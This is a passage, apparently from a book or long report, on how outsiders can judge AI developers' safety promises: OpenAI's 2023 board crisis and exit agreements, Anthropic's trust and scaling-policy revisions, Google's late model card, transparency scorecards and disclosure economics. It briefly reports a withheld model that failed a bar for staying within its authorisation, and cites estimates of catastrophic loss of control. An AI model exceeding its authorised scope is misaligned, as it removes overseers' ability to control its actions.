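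A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign. Growth in the total may only mean that more people have seen the text. This applies equally to the 134,015 names the Future of Life Institute shows under its 2025 statement on superintelligence. A survey at least records the people who disagree. In a 2016 survey cited by the Centre for the Governance of AI, AI researchers on average gave a 9% chance that machines better than people at every task would turn out extremely badly, possibly including human extinction, and a 27% chance that they would turn out extremely well. Only about a fifth of the researchers approached answered. Still, those averages indicate how large the respondents thought the risk was. The extinction statement does not, because a person who puts the risk at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% could both have signed it.

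The signers with separate evidence were mainly people at the developers, who had worked with models before release and seen results nobody else had. Their signatures could have added the most, but readers couldn't tell from a signature what the person had seen, and these signers also had the largest financial interest in how the public understood the risk.

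## OpenAI's board dispute and staff departures, 2023 and 2024

In addition to its executives' assurances, OpenAI offered the public a board with the power to remove them. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023. According to a *Wired* article reposted by Ray's Curation (2023), he presented the company's structure on his world tour that year as a safeguard against irresponsible development. The board fired him in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back.

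### The board's powers on paper

When OpenAI created its capped-profit arm, it explained how the non-profit's board would keep investors from taking over. According to OpenAI (2019), only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter first, even if this cost them everything they had put in, and the paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. The operating agreement, quoted in a critics' letter from Not For Private Gain, also ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

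These rules dealt with the directors' interests. A director who owns no shares has less reason to approve a risky release. But the rules did little to ensure that directors knew what was happening inside the company. They got that information largely from the executives they were supposed to supervise.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman and company president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

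### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

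Fortune (2023) reported that investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend and that Murati moved to rehire him. The board instead replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

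On 21 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. The messages to staff from Altman and Taylor in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* say that the company had lost no employees or customers, and that Microsoft had been "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return had failed.

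OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman and used it, but could not make the decision last. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told *Wired*. The company's value lay in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could offer its computers to another company. A board in that position can enforce its decision only if it persuades enough of the staff that it is right, and the directors barely tried to explain themselves.

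The letter from several hundred employees was good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, but poor evidence about his candour with the board, because few employees had seen how he dealt with it. They also had money at stake, since the dispute endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

### What the review found

Taylor and Summers, who got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his ouster. The firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

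OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat.

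The summary says that the November announcement accurately gave the old board's reasons for dismissing Altman, so the directors evidently believed what they wrote. It does not say whether they were right that he had not been candid, which most readers would want to know. Even if his conduct did not require dismissal, it may still have justified it.

Toner gave examples in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she was still revisiting the matter, and repeated the review's finding that safety concerns had not driven the board's decision. Both accounts may be true, because directors who think they are getting bad information about safety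 have a reason to act even if no particular product worries them. Without the full report, outsiders have to decide whether to trust Toner, who had been dismissed from the board, or Taylor, who had backed Altman after she helped remove him.

### The Superalignment team and its computers

In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years. This was unusually specific for a safety claim, but outsiders could not check it because only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and who was using it.

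Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line quoted in TechTarget's *AI companies losing public trust in safety*. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near its 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

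Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer joint reply, he and Brockman said OpenAI had helped make the world aware of the risks and was willing to delay releases to meet its safety standards. After five US senators asked about the promise of computing power, Altman said in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

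The original promise was for research on controlling superintelligent systems, whereas "safety efforts" across a company can also include filtering harmful requests to a chatbot, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. The 2023 wording set no yearly minimum, so the company could say in 2024 that it still had three years to deliver. The reports of refused requests are fairly strong evidence that the team did not get what its members expected, but they can't establish that OpenAI broke the promise, partly because the company had never said how it would count what it delivered.

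### The exit agreements

On the day Leike explained his departure, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, left without signing the agreement. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

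Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about it. *Vox* then published company documents from 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI powers of this kind. This made his claim not to have known much less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he lied, because executives sign many documents without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

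The agreements had also made the silence of former employees less informative to outsiders. If employees must leave quietly to keep their shares, worried and contented ones will both tend to do so, and their silence is almost no evidence either way. This undermines the inference someone might have made before May 2024 that things were probably fine at OpenAI because dozens of researchers had left and hardly any had complained.

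### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. It argued that the companies had little obligation to share what they knew about their systems' risks, which left employees among the few people who could hold them to account.

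The letter's signers asked developers to stop using agreements that bar criticism, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked developers not to punish people who go public after other routes fail. They said existing whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Some later laws partly addressed this gap.

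OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline, which the board had set up after the WilmerHale review. The hotline met part of the signers' request by giving worried employees a way to reach the company, but the signers had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent body.

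### The Johansson dispute

The evidence supported OpenAI better in the best-known dispute of that spring, over whether ChatGPT's Sky voice imitated Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI had released Sky in September 2023, and used it on 13 May 2024 to demonstrate improvements to ChatGPT's spoken conversation. Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI companion. Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice the system in September 2023, that she had declined, and that Sky sounded eerily like her. OpenAI paused the voice but denied copying hers, and said it had cast another actress before contacting Johansson. TechTarget reported that *The Washington Post* then found records supporting the denial.

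The records show whose voice it was, but not why Altman approached Johansson again shortly before the demonstration or what he wanted people to infer from his post. The most widespread accusation, that OpenAI had copied Johansson's voice after she refused, was probably false. A count of the headlines against OpenAI that May would have included this accusation alongside the reports about exit agreements, which were supported by documents.

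### Why people believe insiders, and how insiders go wrong

People tend to trust sources they see as knowledgeable, similar to themselves, and honest or transparent, according to *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005), a summary of more than fifty years of research. Former employees seem knowledgeable because they have seen things that outsiders can't, and they seem honest when they give something up to speak. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his savings to remain free to criticise OpenAI, and few people would do that for a criticism they didn't believe.

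His sacrifice shows that he was sincere, but a sincere employee may have seen only part of the company. A researcher on the Superalignment team would know that the company had refused a request for chips, but might not know what other teams had asked for or whether the company was protecting a safety project elsewhere. People who have lost an internal argument also tend to remember the other side's reasons as worse than they were. Those who criticize the company publicly are not a representative sample of its researchers, because those who think it is doing reasonably well usually stay and have little reason to say so publicly.

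Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival on safety, within two weeks of resigning, and Sutskever founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. Once at Anthropic, Leike had a stake in how the two companies compared. Neither move shows that his complaint was wrong, since someone who cares about safety would naturally go where he thinks people take it more seriously.

Some of the insiders' claims are better supported than others. Readers need hardly any trust in the people who revealed the exit agreements, because anyone could read the documents and OpenAI admitted the clause existed. The claim of a computing shortage rests on Leike's statement and the matching accounts of several unnamed people. Leike's claim that safety had taken a back seat is his informed judgement of the company's culture, and a colleague with the same access could have disagreed.

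### Slovic's study of how trust is lost

Many Americans already distrusted the AI industry before the events of May 2024. In a Markkula Center poll of 3,000 adults in November 2023, reported by TechTarget, 55% said AI companies were not considering ethics when developing AI. Irina Raicu, who directs the centre's internet ethics programme, told TechTarget that trust was probably lower than at any time since she began following the subject. The poll preceded the departures, so it could not measure any effect they had on trust.

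The best-known explanation of why one bad month can outweigh years of good conduct comes from research on nuclear power. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported a survey of 103 college students in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). The students read 45 invented news events about a nuclear plant, said whether each would raise or lower their trust in its management, and rated the strength of the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful). They rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the survey's archive record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998).

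Bad news had a far greater effect than good news. Many students gave the top rating to events such as officials falsifying records or lying to the government, while few gave it to good news such as a year without reported safety problems. The only good news with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe.

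Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie is a definite incident, while safe operation produces none. They also carry more psychological weight. People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Finally, distrust sustains itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid contact that might change their minds and interpret new events to fit what they already believe. TechTarget's article may be a small example of this, as it listed the Johansson dispute among the "missteps" that had damaged the industry while reporting that the records supported OpenAI.

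Some of the asymmetry is also correct reasoning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a well-run plant has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a reported problem, and a badly run one has an 80% chance. A year without a reported problem should then raise a neighbour's belief that the plant is well run from 50% to only 54%. If 1% of well-run plants and 20% of badly run ones falsify records, discovering falsified records should lower that belief from 50% to about 5%. The local board was probably persuasive for the same reason, since managers with something to hide would be unlikely to accept it.

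Slovic's students were imagining a fictitious plant, and his good and bad events did not match in seriousness, so the study doesn't show how large the asymmetry is in general. In two later surveys, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the nuclear or food industry. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, studying genetically modified food in Britain in 2004, confirmed that bad news had more effect overall, but people with firm views for or against the technology tended to read events in line with those views. So a scandal probably damages trust most among the undecided, and may have little effect on a company's loyal supporters.

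### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it in September 2024, when the company made it an independent board committee that could delay a model's release until the committee's safety concerns were resolved (Tweakers, *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chairman.

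The members come from the board of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and that board elects its own new directors. Since October 2025 the Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation can appoint and replace all the corporation's directors. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but nearly all its other directors sit on both boards, so mostly the same people are responsible for the mission and the business. In October 2025 the Foundation held a 26% stake in the corporation, worth about $130 billion.

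Not For Private Gain objected that directors of the new corporation would no longer have a duty to put the mission ahead of investors. OpenAI replies that the non-profit remains in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained a commitment that safety decisions would come before financial considerations, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. That commitment gives officials outside the company some grounds to intervene, whereas the 2019 structure had largely left intervention to the board.

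Very little is public about how the committee has used its power. In the same article, from late 2025, Kolter said it could request delays but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Relaying a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee had the final say on releases and that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents. Later in September, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. The decision shows that someone at OpenAI can stop a release, but not that the committee would stop one the executives wanted.

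That month Paul Christiano, who has a strong reputation for independence, also joined the committee. He had helped develop a standard method of training language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021 to do alignment research elsewhere. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Because the committee keeps its decisions confidential, outsiders can verify little of its behavior or results.

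### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its guarantee is a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust owns a special share that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. It has five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which says that no trustee has a financial stake in the company.

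NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trust controls four of the company's seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes more limited control, based on the share filing. The trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders elect three more in votes where the founders hold 50.1%. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control that committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is to sit on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

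The trustees can't block a model themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they also can't dismiss the chief executive, because they can act only through the directors they elect. They have appointed directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but no public account describes them removing a director or opposing the founders over safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months in 2026, though at a time when the company believed it was ahead. This is some evidence that Anthropic will accept delay, but it didn't test the trust, because the two sides agreed.

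All seven of Anthropic's co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve its trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees' powers. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure.

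OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss their chief executive themselves, and needed only four votes to do it. Anthropic's trustees would first have to find and appoint directors willing to do the same. They would then face a staff of 5,300 who, by NPR's estimate, hold $232 billion of the company's shares.

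## Published safety policies and disclosure laws, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders seldom learn what directors and trustees have prevented, because boards deliberate in private. From 2023, developers also made written promises, which anyone could compare with what the companies did. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted voluntary commitments from the White House. They agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, with some outside help, and to protect the model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model, from theft. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), they also agreed to publish "transparency reports" on each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July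 2024.

*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, noted that some of the companies' commitments called for third-party oversight without saying who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. In practice, the companies reported on themselves, mostly through system cards. They also began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they trigger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

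Altman's Senate testimony did not commit OpenAI to anything specific. In a published framework, a developer can commit to taking a specific step before proceeding if a model has a specific capability. Readers can later check whether the developer did so, often without knowing any machine learning. This gives the public some of the small, checkable claims that Goldman's novice needs to build up a track record.

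### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest framework to follow over time because the company keeps every version online. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of that time, and ASL-3 covered models that posed the next level of risk, such as one that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Each level required safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

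The policy made two promises about what would happen as models improved. The first was to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on up the scale. Without that promise, a company could build a model, see what it could do, and then write rules that the model already met. The second, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes from the original text, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures.

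Anthropic loosened its policy in October 2024. An ASL now meant a set of safeguards instead of a class of model. Anthropic replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and it extended the interval between assessments from three months to six. The revision also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk, so the pledge to pause was already conditional by then.

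In the version history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) listed failures to follow the 2023 text. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these failures had posed no more than minimal risk. The admission has some value because no outsider could have found the second failure, but Anthropic chose which failures to describe and how serious to call them.

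Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 came due in May 2025. On 14 May, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that day that the current policy lacked the promised definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments whenever it liked, saying that the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

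After publication, Anthropic added that its policy did say which capabilities would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is nearing those capabilities, and that the company had not published these. The outlet also corrected its account to note that, although the main version history did not mention the dropped promise, a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. Anthropic had therefore kept roughly half of the promise and removed the other half through its published procedure, recording the change where few readers would look. A reporter could establish this by comparing documents, which nobody could have done with OpenAI's promise of computing power a year earlier.

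### Dropping the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

The new policy still requires a delay in some situations involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. But if just one careless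 competitor is close behind, neither rule applies. Anthropic decides which situation it is in, and concedes in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state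 hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

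This is a serious argument about how to reduce risk, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The pledge was informative because keeping it might have hurt the company badly. A promise to delay only when the company is unlikely to lose its position by delaying is much weaker evidence of how it would act under pressure. Anthropic says in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

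Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made this change. It says it rejected the option of defining ASL-4 so weakly that it would always comply, because that would have gone against the policy's intent. It announced the change and gave reasons that outsiders can dispute. The same version introduced the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, with outside reviews in some circumstances. Without that requirement, the public might never have seen the eight numbered claims behind the August rating of "low". A revision in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers. Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company can.

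In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Stuart Russell said that companies had promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures and were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy supports a narrower criticism. It allows the company to go ahead when the absolute risk is high if the company's own contribution to that risk is small, but the company must then say so publicly and get approval from its board and the trust.

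The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. OpenAI had revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

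### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In its best-known lapse, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is its name for a system card. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. By the end of the month, anyone could use the model in Google's app. Google published a short first version of the card on 16 April, which Obsolete called light on details.

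In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. The testing may well have been thorough, but under the White House commitments companies promised a report for each significant public release, and it is hard to call a model unreleased when millions of people can use it. If companies can postpone a report by calling a release experimental, the promise no longer determines when the public sees the evidence.

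### Three attempts to keep score

Three groups have systematically reviewed the published documents. The oldest scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data, the computing power it used and how people use the finished model. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

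Part of the fall from 58 is probably due to the researchers rewriting many of the indicators in 2025. The earlier rise from 37 to 58 was also due in large part to a change in method, since the 2024 edition asked companies to send in reports and many disclosed new facts when they did. Cases where a company stopped publishing something are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

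*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They gave a point only when a document showed that the company had done what the phrase described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with four.

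The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, while its results section gives 22.9%. The second figure cannot be right, because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average could not exceed 20.8%. By contrast, fourteen companies scored 100% on watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or images to watermark.

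Vague commitments limited the study's findings. The two scorers agreed on only 75.6% of their initial scores, partly because phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams" can mean almost anything. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also excluded leaks and press reports, so *Vox*'s documents on OpenAI's exit agreements could not have affected the company's score.

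The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on a broad range of safety practices. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, using public documents, journalism and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

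| Developer | White House commitments met (documents to December 2024) | Change in Transparency Index, 2024 to 2025 (points) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | −5 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | −14 | 2.28 |
| Google | 76.7% | −6 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | −29 | 1.32 |

All three scorecards rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. This matters least for the Transparency Index, which measures publication. A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. IBM's 95 shows that a developer can disclose nearly everything on the list, but it is little evidence of how IBM would handle a dangerous model. In the White House study, a zero can mean that the company broke its commitment or that it kept it and published nothing. A point is also weak evidence that the commitment changed what a company did, since every company reports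 its models' capabilities and would do so anyway to sell them.

The institute that produces the Safety Index says it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful. A company that published a careful description of safeguards it didn't apply would therefore get a better grade than one that applied them without disclosing them. The institute is also an advocate. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Russell and David Krueger, two of the seven graders, have campaigned publicly on extinction risk. A reader who thinks the risk is small can expect to disagree with the grades, though none of this makes them wrong.

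The three scorecards are also not fully independent. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study, and the White House study used a method taken from the Index. Their shared finding that companies disclose too little is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### When silence is bad news

Two of the scorecards give a company no credit for an indicator if it has published nothing about it. Economists have an argument for treating silence this way. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who don't.

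Suppose that companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, and that each wants the public to rate it as highly as possible. If all of them stay silent, the public's best guess about each is the average, 50. A company that scores 80 is underrated, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. The silent companies now range from 0 to 50, and the best guess about them falls to 25. Those between 25 and 50 would then do better to publish, which lowers the guess to 12.5, and the process repeats. In the end, every company except the worst publishes, and the public can assume that a silent company has a score of zero.

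This result depends on several conditions, and small departures from them can stop the process early. If it worked for AI, disclosure laws would hardly be necessary.

One assumption is that a company loses nothing by publishing. Suppose instead that it loses the equivalent of 10 points in staff time, secrets or legal exposure. A company with a score of 20 then nets 10 by publishing. If everyone below 20 stays silent, the silent average is also 10, so the company at 20 does equally well either way and those below it do better by staying silent. With a loss of 30 points, companies stay silent up to a score of 60, and the correct guess about a silent one is 30. For AI developers, the loss varies by subject. Wan and colleagues found that companies are especially secretive about training data, and they note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Publishing exactly how a company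 guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Silence on these subjects is therefore weaker evidence of bad practice than silence about whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, since a company loses almost nothing by publishing that.

Another condition is that everyone knows the company has the evidence. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that when some companies have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it, companies with bad results can hide among them. Suppose half of the companies have never measured their safety. With the same numbers as before, companies with results below about 41 stay silent, and the correct guess about any silent company is also about 41, far above zero. The situation in AI is similar. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model trained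 on the test answers will look better than it is, but an outsider can't tell whether a company measured the overlap and disliked the result or never measured it. A company can also look carefully and still not know what its evidence means, as Anthropic's account of its biology tests shows.

The argument also assumes that companies cannot lie. If a seller says a box holds a hundred apples, the buyer can count them, but nobody outside a developer can check a published rating of "low" in a similar way. A company with poor safety could therefore publish the same rating. Readers who assumed the worst of silent companies and believed every company that spoke would reward confident statements, whether or not they were true.

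Finally, the audience has to notice when a company withholds information and hold it against the company. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people are not suspicious enough when someone chooses to withhold information. Most chatbot users have never opened a system card and would not know that a section was missing. Scorecards help because they combine many omissions into one number that a newspaper can print. Even so, the pressure to disclose seems mild. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companies want to avoid the bottom but have no incentive to reach the top. If the public strongly penalised withholding, the better companies in that group would have a reason to publish more to stand out.

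A limited version of the argument still holds. A company's silence is a bad sign when publishing would be easy and safe, the company almost certainly has the information, and it has promised to publish. Google's late model card met all these conditions, so the delay reasonably counted against Google, though only a little, because it did publish the card.

### What the disclosure laws require

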